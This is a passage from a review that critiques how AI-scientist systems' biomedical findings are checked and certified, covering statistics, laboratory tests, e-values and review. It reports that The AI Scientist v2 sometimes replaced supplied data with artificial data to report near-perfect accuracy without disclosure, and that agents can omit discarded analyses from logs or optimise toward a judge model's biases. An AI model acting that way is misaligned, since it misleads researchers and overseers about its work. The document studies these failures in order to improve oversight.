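"Refuted" is too strong for the first claim, because four cell lines are too few to show that it is false. They can be ranked in 24 orders, and two of these (one rising, one falling) give a perfect correlation. Even a perfect correlation would therefore occur by chance 8.3% of the time, so this two-sided test could not have reached the 0.05 level. Eighteen of the 24 orders (75%) give a correlation at least as strong as the observed one, which almost exactly matches the share of random gene sets that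 do. The data contain no evidence for the claim, so Kosmos was wrong to present the result as a discovery.

The evidence for CDO1 is weaker than the verdict suggests, because the audit tested the gene on the same cell lines that Kosmos had analysed before picking it. Some genes always rank in the top 0.39%, so a system that scans all genes and reports one near the top will always pass this test. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that independent data would have been better. They also suggest that published work on metabolism and stress may have guided Kosmos towards CDO1, which would reduce the selection problem but not remove it.

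Of the 10,000 random genes, 39 also did at least as well as CDO1. With 16 cell lines, a correlation of 0.70 has an uncorrected p-value of about 0.0025, so chance would produce about 25 such genes in 10,000. On these rough figures, nearly two-thirds of the genes that match CDO1 would do so by chance, and the audit can't show whether CDO1's own correlation is also due to chance.

Cancer subtype could also confound the correlation. Kosmos associated the activated group of genes with the basal-like subtype of breast cancer. If basal-like cells have more CDO1 activity and also respond more strongly to radiation, the two will correlate even if CDO1 does not affect the response. Comparing CDO1 with random genes does not rule this out. Repeating the test within one subtype would be a better check, although it would leave even fewer cell lines.

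### Why random signatures predict cancer outcomes

The 12-gene score was statistically significant in a Cox regression (p = 0.007), but in cancer research this is not enough to show that the chosen genes predict outcomes better than random ones. Nusrat and Nusrat cite a 2011 paper by Venet, Dumont and Detours, *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*. The usual explanation is that many genes are more active in dividing cells, and patients with fast-growing tumours tend to do worse. A random set often includes some of these genes, so it can predict survival without any connection to the proposed biology.

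Researchers should therefore compare a signature with random signatures as well as with the usual null hypothesis. In the prostate data, the audit's two measures gave conflicting results. The concordance index is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the patient with the higher score has the earlier recurrence, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The index for Kosmos's score was 0.613, higher than for about 98% of random signatures, but the score's hazard ratio was unremarkable.

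The hazard ratio may be misleading here. It describes the change in risk for each one-unit increase in the score. If a signature's score varies little between patients, one unit is a very large difference, and the hazard ratio can be large even when the score predicts poorly. Nusrat and Nusrat don't describe putting the signatures on a common scale. Most random signatures had a concordance index near 0.5, yet more than a third had a hazard ratio as extreme as that of Kosmos's signature, which suggests that differences in scale played a part. The concordance index doesn't depend on the score's scale, so it is probably the fairer comparison.

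By that measure, the signature does better than the verdict implies, but it has the same weakness as CDO1. Kosmos had already analysed these patients when it proposed the 12 genes. Someone who tried 60 random signatures on the same patients and kept the best would typically get a concordance index about as high. Only a test on new patients can show whether the signature is better than one picked that way.

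The choice of random genes also affects the result. Nusrat and Nusrat note that their method treats genes as interchangeable, although genes in the same pathway tend to be active together. The average of five related genes behaves differently from the average of five unrelated ones, so a closer control would use random sets whose genes are as correlated with each other as the genes being tested.

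### OpenScientist and shuffled disease stages

Roberts and colleagues tested OpenScientist on multiple myeloma, using both an external cohort and a negative control. Multiple myeloma is a cancer of plasma cells, the immune cells that make antibodies. It develops from a precursor condition called MGUS, through a symptomless stage called smouldering myeloma, to active myeloma.

OpenScientist first analysed gene activity in 99 samples and reported that 19,438 of 33,297 genes differed in activity between disease stages. It proposed that myeloma progresses when the unfolded protein response, which helps cells cope with badly folded proteins, breaks down. Roberts and colleagues then gave the system four hypotheses from this run and two versions of an external cohort of 162 samples, one intact and one with the disease stages shuffled among the samples. They did not tell OpenScientist about the shuffling,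 which removed any real connection between stage and gene activity.

| Hypothesis | Intact data | Shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
| The decisive change occurs between MGUS and smouldering myeloma | Rejected: 268 genes changed, compared with 615 between normal cells and MGUS | Rejected: 27 genes changed, compared with 112 |
| The unfolded protein response fails | Supported: two of its genes became less active in later stages (ρ = −0.22 and −0.25) | Not supported |
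| Many genes change between stages | Supported: 6,653 changes | Not supported: 582 changes |
| Gene activity can identify drug targets | Supported: BCMA and PSMB5 were more active | Not supported |

OpenScientist rejected one of its own hypotheses, which is encouraging. But Roberts and colleagues also treat the matching result in the shuffled data as a replication, which it can't be. When the stages are shuffled, the difference between 112 and 27 genes must come from chance or from something unrelated to the disease, such as the number of samples in each group. A larger group makes differences easier to detect, which may also explain part of the difference in the intact data.

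The 582 changes in the shuffled data are also a warning. If no gene truly differs between two groups, a valid Benjamini–Hochberg correction at the 0.05 level should find any significant genes in only about 5% of comparisons. In the shuffled data, 40% of the comparisons had more than 50 significant genes. The p-values may have been invalid, OpenScientist may have applied the correction incorrectly, or this shuffle may have happened to line up with a real difference between samples. Running a hundred shuffles would help distinguish these explanations and take little computing time.

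The shuffled data also give a rough estimate of how many findings in the intact data are false. The 582 changes amount to about 9% of the 6,653 found with the correct labels. For the comparison between normal cells and MGUS, the figure is 18% (112 of 615). Both estimates come from a single shuffle and could be too high or too low, but they are more informative than the nominal 5%.

OpenScientist flagged a problem with the shuffled dataset and reported a signal-to-noise ratio 6.9 times lower than in the intact one. Roberts and colleagues see this as a form of quality control. However, the system could compare the shuffled data with the intact version, which a scientist with a single dataset could not do. It also recommended processing the shuffled data differently "to recover biological signal", although there was none to recover. An agent that followed this advice could keep changing the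 processing until a false signal appeared.

According to the paper's abstract, OpenScientist distinguished true signal from randomised controls. But according to the discussion section, some hypotheses remained statistically supported in randomised data.

The results from the intact data only modestly support the explanations. Correlations of −0.22 and −0.25 account for about 5 or 6% of the variation in the ranks, and they show that two genes become less active without establishing that this decline drives the disease. BCMA and PSMB5 are already targets of approved myeloma drugs, so OpenScientist recovered known targets. The claim that many genes change between stages of a cancer is so broad that almost any real dataset would support it.

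### Drug candidates in the laboratory

In a laboratory experiment, the researcher decides which cells receive a drug. If treated and untreated cells grow under the same conditions, a difference between them can't come from a patient's age or the stage of a tumour. This makes an experiment much better evidence of cause and effect than another set of correlations.

Two AI systems, Robin and Co-Scientist, have proposed drugs that researchers then tested on cells. *Nature* published both studies on 19 May 2026. Nature Asia reports that such treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Both systems start mainly from the literature instead of a table of omics data, so their success rates may not apply to PROTEUS or Kosmos.

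*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI system of the same name searched for drugs against dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. A layer of cells behind the retina normally engulfs and digests material shed by the light-sensing cells. Robin proposed strengthening this process and suggested 30 drugs. A language model ranked them, and the researchers tested the top five. One, Y-27632, increased the uptake of fluorescent beads. Robin then used the results to suggest more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. Ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan, had the strongest effect.

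Y-27632 and ripasudil both block ROCK, an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton, so their successes are not independent. One of the papers in Robin's literature search had already reported that Y-27632 improves uptake in these cells. The new idea was to use such a drug against dry macular degeneration.

The size of ripasudil's effect is uncertain. Robin's data-analysis agent calculated a 7.5-fold increase in uptake, while a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. Ghareeb and colleagues describe the two analyses as similar apart from a background correction that made little difference, which leaves a fourfold gap unexplained. The evidence that ripasudil outperformed Y-27632 is also weak, because the cells received 100 micromoles per litre of ripasudil and only 20 of Y-27632. The researchers say a proper comparison would need more doses and longer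 treatment.

The beads were also a substitute. Robin had suggested using material from light-sensing cells, which is what the retinal layer actually digests, but the researchers chose beads because they were available. A May 2026 update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) reports further validation in primary human retinal cells, which are closer to the tissue in a patient than the original cell line. It also describes another candidate, KL001, which Robin predicted would work through the cell's daily rhythm.

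Co-Scientist's main laboratory test was on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* reports that oncologists chose five of 30 highly ranked drugs for testing, and three reduced the viability of leukaemia cells. The researchers then asked Co-Scientist for drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence against this cancer. Experts selected three of these, and one, KIRA6, worked.

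| Test | Candidates proposed | Candidates tested | Who chose them | Successes | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, first round | 30 | 5 | Researchers, following Robin's ranking | Y-27632 was the main hit | Cells given only the solvent |
| Robin, second round | Number not reported | 10 | Researchers | Ripasudil was the strongest | Cells given only the solvent |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs | 30 shared with experts | 5 | Oncologists | 3 | One non-leukaemia cell line |
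| Co-Scientist, new leukaemia drugs | A ranked list | 3 | Experts | 1 | The same cell line |
| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | A ranked list of targets | 3 | Experts | 2 | Described in a separate paper |

The result for KIRA6 depends heavily on the cell line. The paper emphasises that the leukaemia line KG-1a was 18 times as sensitive as the non-leukaemia line TK6. The table shows the concentration that halved viability, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

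| Cell line | Type | KIRA6 concentration (nanomoles per litre) |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6 | Non-leukaemia | 180 |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 |

Two of the four leukaemia lines were therefore less sensitive than the cells the drug was supposed to spare. The researchers suggest that KIRA6 works best on primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells. This is possible, but one sensitive cell line is not enough to establish it. A single non-leukaemia line is also a poor substitute for all of a patient's healthy tissues.

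Co-Scientist also proposed drug combinations, and the researchers tested seven of them in two leukaemia cell lines. A combination is synergistic if it has a larger effect than expected from the drugs' separate effects. Five were synergistic in MOLM-13 and three in KG-1a, but only two in both. Testing for synergy accounts for the strength of each drug, but it doesn't show whether Co-Scientist chooses combinations better than chance. To show that, the researchers would also have to test random combinations of the same drugs.

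### Why hits alone give no error rate

An error rate is the number of failures divided by the number of hypotheses tested. One working drug is impressive if a system proposed two, but much less so if it proposed 200. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a report describes only the success.

Selection can make a success rate hard to interpret even when the number of tests is known. Three of the first five leukaemia drugs tested from Co-Scientist's suggestions worked, but oncologists had picked those five from a list of 30. Nobody tested the other 25, so between three and 28 of the drugs on the list could work. The 60% success rate therefore reflects the oncologists' selection as well as Co-Scientist's suggestions. It is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 95%.

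A success rate also needs to be compared with the rate for drugs chosen without the system, because many drugs harm cells in a dish if the dose is high enough. If 20% of approved drugs would pass the same test, at least three of five drugs chosen at random would pass about 6% of the time, and Co-Scientist's result would be promising but not conclusive. The researchers could have tested random drugs on the same plates, along with drugs that oncologists chose without the system. The Robin study compared drug-treated cells with cells given only solvent, which tests whether a drug has an effect but not whether Robin is good at finding such drugs.

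For Robin, even the number of drugs tested is unclear. Ghareeb and colleagues describe five in the first round, but Rodriques and colleagues say ten. The preprint lists 21 drugs, two of which were given together, making 20 treatments. This fits two rounds of ten better than one round of five and one of ten.

Ghareeb and colleagues also publish Robin's ten candidates for each of ten other diseases, but did not test them in the laboratory. The list for glaucoma includes ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for that disease. Anyone testing these lists would have to count known and new candidates separately, because existing treatments could raise the success rate without adding any discoveries.

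Roberts and colleagues are unusually open about what they left out. Of 88 OpenScientist runs that finished without technical problems, 66 included a dataset, and these covered 29 topics. The paper presents seven of these topics, chosen mainly because the users were engaged and had completed an expert evaluation. The error rate for the other 22 topics is unknown, and users may be more willing to evaluate a run that produced something interesting.

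The developers of Adam, the yeast robot, avoided much of this problem by reporting every hypothesis it tested, including those that failed. Adam's tests were quick, while testing one PROTEUS hypothesis might take months. A laboratory that can run only a few tests can still learn about the whole list by choosing some of the hypotheses at random. Testing ten random hypotheses along with the ten that experts consider most promising would show how good the list is and how much the experts' selection helps.

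### When the effect is real but the explanation is wrong

A laboratory hit may confirm that a drug works without confirming why. Ghareeb and colleagues followed up Robin's first hit by measuring gene activity in cells treated with Y-27632. The gene ABCA1, which makes a pump that removes fats from cells, was about three times as active as in untreated cells. The adjusted p-value was about 10⁻⁸³, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Robin's developers suggest ABCA1 as a possible new target for treating the disease.

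But at least three explanations fit these data. Higher ABCA1 activity might help the cells take up and process more material. It might also result from the extra uptake, because cells that digest more have more fats to remove. Or blocking ROCK might affect ABCA1 and the cell's skeleton separately, with only the effect on the skeleton increasing uptake. Earlier studies had linked Y-27632's effect on uptake to the skeleton.

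Further experiments could distinguish between these explanations. If the drug works through ABCA1, it should lose much of its effect in cells without a working ABCA1 gene. If higher ABCA1 activity only results from increased uptake, other substances that increase uptake should raise it too, even if they don't block ROCK. Ghareeb and colleagues write that they have yet to find out whether the changes in gene activity are specific to Y-27632.

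In Co-Scientist's results, cerivastatin reduced the viability of leukaemia cells, but pravastatin had little or no effect, although both are statins and block the same enzyme. Pravastatin enters most cells less easily, which may explain the difference. Cerivastatin might also harm the cells in some other way. A viability test can't distinguish these possibilities because it measures only how many cells survive. Researchers could add back the substance that the enzyme normally produces and see whether the cells recover.

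The distinction matters when scientists use the explanation to decide what to do next. A drug may help patients even if its mechanism is unknown, but a company that develops a new drug against ABCA1 because of Robin's result would need the explanation to be right. The explanation is usually the main claim of a hypothesis from omics data. For example, reducing PFDN6 in kidney cells could confirm its effect on HMGXB4 but would not test the steps that PROTEUS proposed between the two.

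An effect in cells may also fail to carry over to patients. Binimetinib was among the strongest of Co-Scientist's leukaemia candidates and halved the viability of some cell lines at concentrations as low as two nanomoles per litre. In an earlier clinical trial, however, it had shown limited benefit when given alone to patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to untreated patients, in whom it might make chemotherapy more effective. The cell experiments tested binimetinib on its own, so they do not show whether it would improve chemotherapy in these patients.

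## What certifying a machine-generated discovery would require

Once a mathematical theorem and its proof are written in a formal language, a computer program can settle whether the proof is correct by checking that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but they don't need to trust the author of the proof, human or machine. Biology has no such program, so a claim such as PROTEUS's, that HFM1 variants reduce PFDN6, can only have stronger or weaker evidence. Fang, Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, point out that checking a candidate solution in mathematics costs almost nothing, while a biomedical test is slow, costly and only partly informative.

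A certificate for such a claim could cover any of three things:

- the record: the system ran the analyses it describes, and they gave the results it reports
- the procedure: claims that pass it are wrong at a known rate
- the claim: what it says about biology is true

For example, Kosmos generated the claim that cooled mouse brains recycle nucleotides. The record is sound because the cited notebook contains a correct calculation. The procedure's error rate is barely known because the audit of Kosmos covered only 19 interpretive statements like this one. The claim remains unconfirmed until someone measures how fast the brain makes new nucleotides, for instance by giving mice chemically labelled ingredients.

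The record is the easiest of these to certify. *Pramana* (2026) describes a protocol in which every claim from an agent comes with a function that checks it against the recorded source, and no language model takes part in the check. But an accurate record can describe a worthless result. Corpas, Guio and Fatumo (2026), in *Agentic genomics*, report a case from ClawBio, a shared library of genomics tools for agents. One tool recommended drug doses based on a person's genetic variants. When a computational biologist gave it an empty file, it returned "all-normal" results with doses for 51 drugs. A log of that run could have been correct in every detail. (The current version stops with an error message.)

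### How POPPER tests a hypothesis

POPPER is a system designed to have a known error rate. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, named it after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that tests can refute a hypothesis but never prove it. It takes a finished hypothesis from a person or another AI system and works as follows:

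1. The user states the hypothesis, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2" (a signalling protein of the immune system), and the acceptable false-positive rate, α.
2. A design agent proposes a test of one measurable consequence. It sees the names and descriptions of the available tables and columns, along with earlier tests and their p-values, but not the data.
3. The agent criticises and revises its proposal. A language model then scores how closely the test is tied to the main hypothesis, and POPPER discards tests with low scores.
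4. An execution agent writes and runs the code and returns a p-value.
5. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests.
6. If the product reaches 1/α, POPPER declares the hypothesis validated. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a fixed limit.

POPPER tests the null hypothesis, in this case that ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2. If it cannot reject the null, the hypothesis that ZAP70 does regulate interleukin-2 counts as unvalidated, not as false.

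### Why a product of 20 is enough

An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. One can think of it as the payout from a one-unit bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, neither this bet nor staking the whole payout on the next test makes a profit on average, so the product of the e-values also averages at most 1.

If the null hypothesis is true, the product averages at most 1 across runs, so it can reach 20 in at most 5% of them (0.05 × 20 = 1). A product of 20 or more therefore rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level. For a 10% level, the threshold is 10. The rule still holds if POPPER stops as soon as the product reaches the threshold. Ordinary p-values lack this property, because an analyst who keeps adding data until p < 0.05 will get too many false positives.

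POPPER calculates e-values with the formula

e = κ × p^(κ−1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that someone fixes in advance. With κ = ½, this becomes e = 1/(2√p).

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 2.9 | 36 |

The third test validates the hypothesis at the 5% level. POPPER would have stopped after the second test if the level had been 10%.

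This flexibility reduces statistical power. A product of 36 is about as convincing as a single p-value of 1/36, or 0.028. Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, would give 0.0009 for the same three tests, but it requires the tests to be independent and their number to be fixed in advance. With e-values, a single test reaches 20 only if its p-value is 0.000625 or less, and any p-value above 0.25 lowers the product.

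In Huang, Jin and colleagues' ZAP70 example, the first test gave a p-value of 1.0 and halved the product to 0.5. The second (p = 0.0088) raised it to 2.67, the third produced no p-value, and the fourth (p = 0.00047) raised it to 30.78. The three p-values alone would give about 61, twice the published figure, so POPPER seems to have counted the third test as a p-value of 1. That is the cautious choice, because dropping tests that produce no p-value could introduce bias if those failures depend on the data.

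### False positives in shuffled data

Huang, Jin and colleagues measured POPPER's false positive rate by shuffling the columns of their datasets. This breaks the real relationships between the columns, so any hypothesis that POPPER validated in the shuffled data was a false positive. For the main results, they set the limit on this rate at 10% instead of the usual 5%. They used three sets of hypotheses. One, DiscoveryBench, comes from published research in six fields. The other two concern genes that regulate the immune signals interleukin-2 or interferon-gamma, and POPPER tested them in 22 tables with about 85 million records.

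| | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| False positives without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| False positives with Fisher's method | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
| True hypotheses validated, POPPER | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |

The false-positive rates are close to the limit or below it. The 10.3% rate is slightly above, but within the variation between runs. POPPER also missed about four in ten true hypotheses, so failing its test is weak evidence against a claim.

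These figures come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, the false-positive rate was 23% on DiscoveryBench and 78% for interleukin-2. With GPT-4o, the model behind PROTEUS, it was 14.3% and 9.6%. The mathematics was the same each time, but the weaker models designed or ran tests that broke its assumptions. A certificate from POPPER would therefore have to specify the language model, and the false-positive rate would have to be measured again for each new model.

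Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians also tested interleukin-2 hypotheses. Their error rates did not differ significantly from POPPER's, and POPPER was 9.7 times faster. But the comparison included only nine true and nine false hypotheses, too few to show that POPPER and the experts are equally accurate.

### What the guarantee assumes

The first condition is that if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every test must also be true. The second ZAP70 test, which measured correlations between ZAP70 and interleukin-2 pathway genes across human tissues, does not meet this condition. ZAP70 is active mainly in T cells and related immune cells, so a tissue with many T cells will have more activity of both, whether or not one regulates the other. ZAP70 does help switch on interleukin-2, but many T-cell genes that have no such role would pass the same test.

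Shuffling can't reveal this problem, because it removes the correlation that T cells cause along with all the others. The measured 8 to 10% is the false-positive rate when there is no association. The rate at which POPPER mistakes a confounded association for regulation could be much higher, and nobody has measured it. The relevance check is supposed to catch such tests, but it is lenient. In a sample of 90 proposed tests, it rated 85% as strongly implied by the hypothesis, while three of the paper's authors gave that rating to 77%.

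New evidence must also be valid given the earlier tests. An agent that ran the same test four times, with p = 0.04 each time, would get a product of 2.5⁴, or about 39, although the repeats added no information. POPPER's design agent tries to avoid redundant tests, but two different tests on the same patients can still share much of their evidence. The proof also requires that the model learned nothing from the data it tests during training. POPPER uses well-known public databases, however, and a model trained on papers about them may be able to predict which tests will succeed.

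The p-values have to be right, and Miao, Mu and colleagues found that agents often get them wrong when the data are difficult. If an agent reports three p-values that are each ten times too small, each e-value will be about 3.2 times too large and their product about 32 times too large. When Huang, Jin and colleagues examined 128 failed runs, the most common problem was misreading a p-value (35.9%), for example by accepting one from an invalid test. They saw no signs of deliberate p-hacking.

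Finally, a hypothesis cannot be tested on the same data that suggested it. A search through the kidney study's proteins can produce a p-value of 0.0001 by chance. That gives an e-value of 50, which is high enough for POPPER to validate the result after one test. POPPER could therefore check PROTEUS's kidney cancer hypotheses on data from other patients, but not on the tumours PROTEUS had already searched.

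*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) treats POPPER as proof that agents can look for flaws instead of building a story, but notes that it has worked only with existing databases. The paper proposes that agents also design new experiments that could distinguish between rival explanations. For ZAP70, that might mean disabling the gene in T cells and measuring interleukin-2. The result would depend much less on which cells are common in which tissue.

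### From one hypothesis to many

POPPER limits the chance of validating any one false hypothesis but not the share of validated hypotheses that are false, as Huang, Jin and colleagues stress. If all 360 of PROTEUS's hypotheses were false, POPPER could still validate about 18 of them at the 5% level.

The simplest correction is Bonferroni's. For the 36 hypotheses from one dataset, each would need a product of 36/0.05 = 720 instead of 20. Reaching 720 would take five tests, each with a p-value of 0.01, and five was the most tests POPPER could run on any hypothesis in these experiments.

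A less strict option is e-BH, a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values. It ranks the *M* hypotheses from the largest e-value to the smallest and accepts all those down to the last one that reaches its limit, which is *M*/(α*k*) at rank *k*. With 36 hypotheses and a false discovery rate of 5%, the limits are:

| Rank | e-value needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 720 |
| 5 | 144 |
| 10 | 72 |
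| 20 | 36 |
| 36 | 20 |

The product of 36 from the worked example would count only if e-BH accepted at least 20 of the 36 hypotheses. The method works no matter how the e-values depend on each other, which is important when all the hypotheses concern the same patients. Huang, Jin and colleagues suggest using it with POPPER but have not tested the combination.

Both corrections require a known number of hypotheses, but an AI scientist can keep adding more. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) addresses the case where a scientist or a language-model agent tests some hypotheses, learns from the results and then proposes others. "Online" methods decide on each hypothesis as it arrives. One of them, LORD, gives the system an allowance for false positives that shrinks with every test and grows with every discovery.

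*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives an example in which an AI scientist tries to improve a program for classifying wines. The first idea has a p-value of 0.00009, below its limit of 0.00027, so it counts as a discovery. That raises the limit for the second idea to 0.00247. The second idea's p-value of 0.048 would have passed the usual limit of 0.05 but is far too high for this one. The third has a p-value of 0.00001 and passes. The software also keeps the validation data in a file that the AI-written code can't open while it is optimising, so the system doesn't rely on the agent to avoid the data.

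No one has yet combined these parts into a certified AI scientist for omics data. According to *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), which uses e-values to study the behaviour of AI models, work on AI scientists has not provided provable guarantees for their findings.

### What a reviewer can see

Without a guarantee, the usual safeguard is review. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines what review can detect in the work of two AI scientists, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both do machine-learning research, not biology, but some of their faults also occur in omics research.

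One experiment tested how the systems choose which result to report. The researchers collected five attempts at the same task and ranked them by performance on the training and validation data. They then swapped the test scores so that the best attempt had the worst score, and vice versa. A sound system should ignore the test scores when choosing. The AI Scientist v2 picked the worst attempt in 49% of trials after the swap, compared with none before it. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%. Choosing a result by its test score is the same error as choosing the survival cut-off with the lowest p-value.

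In another experiment, the researchers randomly reversed 20 or 30% of the test labels, so accuracy on those labels could hardly exceed 80 or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 97 to 100% in four of its 20 runs. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller or artificial dataset, and sometimes did not mention this in its papers.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah then tested whether a language model reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect four kinds of flaw. For each kind, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. They gave it either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

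| Flaw | Caught, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data leaking into training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of metric | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best result | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

Reviews for flaws had an overall accuracy of 51.4% with the paper alone, about the same as guessing, and 74.0% with the logs and code. Suppose 20% of projects have a given flaw. Among the projects that pass a review of the paper alone, 19% would still have it, barely fewer than before the review. With the logs and code, that share would fall to 7%, but about six in ten of the projects flagged would not have the flaw.

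Real reviews may go less well. The model's prompt specified which flaw to look for, while a journal's reviewer has to consider every possible flaw. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah also planted some of the flaws themselves. To create leaks, they changed the code and edited the logs to match, so the reviewer could find evidence in both. If a log left out a discarded analysis, the reviewer would not have that evidence. The software around the agent should therefore write the log, because an agent that writes its own can omit things.

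### Language models as judges

Using a language model as the reviewer saves time. However, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, explains that if a system learns by keeping the drafts its own reviewer scores highly, it learns to satisfy that reviewer's biases. If the reviewer gives higher scores to detailed mechanisms, the system will write more of them, whether or not the data support them.

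Several different models might catch more errors than one. BioResearcher, a system for drug research, compares models claim by claim. Kinas, Krawczyk and colleagues (2026), in *BIORESEARCHER*, describe the steps:

1. Several models each draft the same section of a report.
2. The system splits the drafts into single claims, each with a supporting quotation and a confidence level.
3. It groups claims on the same topic and marks each group as full agreement, partial agreement or conflict.
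4. Each model reads the others' positions and restates or revises its own. This repeats until no model disagrees and the average confidence is high enough, or until a maximum number of rounds.
5. The system writes the final section from the drafts, the claims and the final positions, using only the sources assigned to that section.

This is better than comparing whole reports, in which one false claim can be missed among many true ones. But agreement is strong evidence only if the models make different mistakes. If three models are each wrong about 10% of claims and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about one claim in 1,000. If they rely on the same misleading source, all three may be wrong about one in ten. The debate also weakens the evidence, because a model may change its answer to match the others. The models' positions before they see each other's would be more informative.

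BioResearcher's developers tested it on 30 questions about biomarkers, which are measurements that predict how a disease or treatment will go. The correct biomarker was among its ten suggestions 74.7% of the time, compared with 68.9% for OpenAI Deep Research. It also left out a plausible wrong answer 96.8% of the time, though an empty list would have scored 100% on that measure. Kinas and colleagues did not run the system without the debate, so its contribution is unknown. On BAISBench's questions about single-cell data, BioResearcher scored 0.758 and Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, scored 0.759.

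### How much expert time a certificate takes

Corpas and colleagues argue that agents move the bottleneck in genomics from building an analysis to validating it. A pilot programme in Australia supports this. In the University of Melbourne's *When AI co-scientists accelerate the pace of science*, three research teams describe what happened when they gave an AI system their questions and public data.

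One team studied proteins in amniotic fluid. The system's main claim was that cells sort these proteins according to the age of the fetus. The team found that this claim rested on a few samples and that there was a simpler explanation, which is that different fetal tissues contribute to the fluid as pregnancy advances. A team working on cancer genes received a sensible ranking, but many of the references led to unrelated papers, and the team found it hard to decide what would count as a correct answer. The article does not report how long the checking took.

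A Kosmos report with three or four accounts of 25 claims each contains 75 to 100 claims. If an expert needs an hour per claim, checking the report takes about two weeks or more of full-time work, while the run that produces it takes at most 12 hours.

Experts can certify a procedure by estimating its error rate from a random sample of its claims. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of claims are wrong, they would have to check 59 claims and find no errors. If about one in five claims is wrong, as in the Kosmos audit, they would need to check about 250 to measure the rate to within five percentage points. A company or a group of laboratories could manage that. However, the result would apply only to the same version of the system, similar data and the same type of claim. Synthesis statements would need their own sample, since they are wrong more often than simple results. Developers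 also replace their models often enough that an audit could be out of date before it is finished.

Even a careful expert can judge only whether the evidence supports a claim. If the audit must establish whether the claims are true, each one needs an experiment, and 59 experiments take far more than 59 hours.

### Traceability, reasoning and experiments

Researchers disagree about how much of this is necessary. Mitchener and colleagues designed Kosmos so that every statement links to the code or paper behind it, and they let experts choose which claims to pursue. This is reasonable if a report is a source of leads. A scientist who can follow a link and reject a bad idea in an hour may tolerate one wrong statement in five. But the links help least with interpretations, and they don't show the other analyses the system tried. A reader without the right expertise may also mistake the links for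 proof.

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that a checkable result is not enough. In their view, if an agent ignores contrary evidence and still gets the right answer, nobody knows whether it will be right on the next problem, so its success does not justify trusting what it produces. In their chemical analysis and molecular structure tasks, the chance that an agent succeeded on every attempt fell below 5% after four to six attempts. They conclude that developers need to train models to reason properly, and that until then the agents' process cannot justify the knowledge it produces.

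One can object that a claim's origin doesn't matter if the claim later passes a fair test. Anyone can count the DNA repeats that Claude found, however it found them. A measured error rate would also include errors caused by bad reasoning, without anyone having to inspect the reasoning. But the rate is informative only if new problems resemble those used to measure it, and a system that chooses its own questions may move to problems that don't. Their argument is therefore strongest for open-ended discovery, especially when no outside test is available, and weak against a claim that an independent laboratory has confirmed.

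Fang, Zitnik and colleagues want experiments to be part of a closed loop, in which an AI system proposes a hypothesis, a laboratory or clinic tests it, and the result changes the next hypothesis. Some AI findings have already passed laboratory tests, but in their view the evidence for a full loop is still often anecdotal. *Autonomous Research Agents* found only nine systems that close the loop. A program does the checking in seven of them, and physical experiments had validated only one, CAMEO, a materials-science system from 2020 that does not use a language model.

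A stronger version of this position, which Fang, Zitnik and colleagues do not state, is that only experiments can settle a biological claim. This is mostly right for claims about cause and effect in cells, since no amount of correlation in the kidney data would show that losing PFDN6 changes HMGXB4. But an experiment can fail for technical reasons, or test one step of a chain and leave the others open. Some claims, such as whether a protein predicts survival, need data from more patients rather than a laboratory experiment.

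Fang, Zitnik and colleagues propose that the AI system keep a record linking each experimental result to the hypothesis behind it. If that record included failures, readers could calculate an error rate, which they can't do from reports of single successes. Experiments on a random sample of hypotheses would then certify the procedure as well as the claims tested.

### What journals and regulators require

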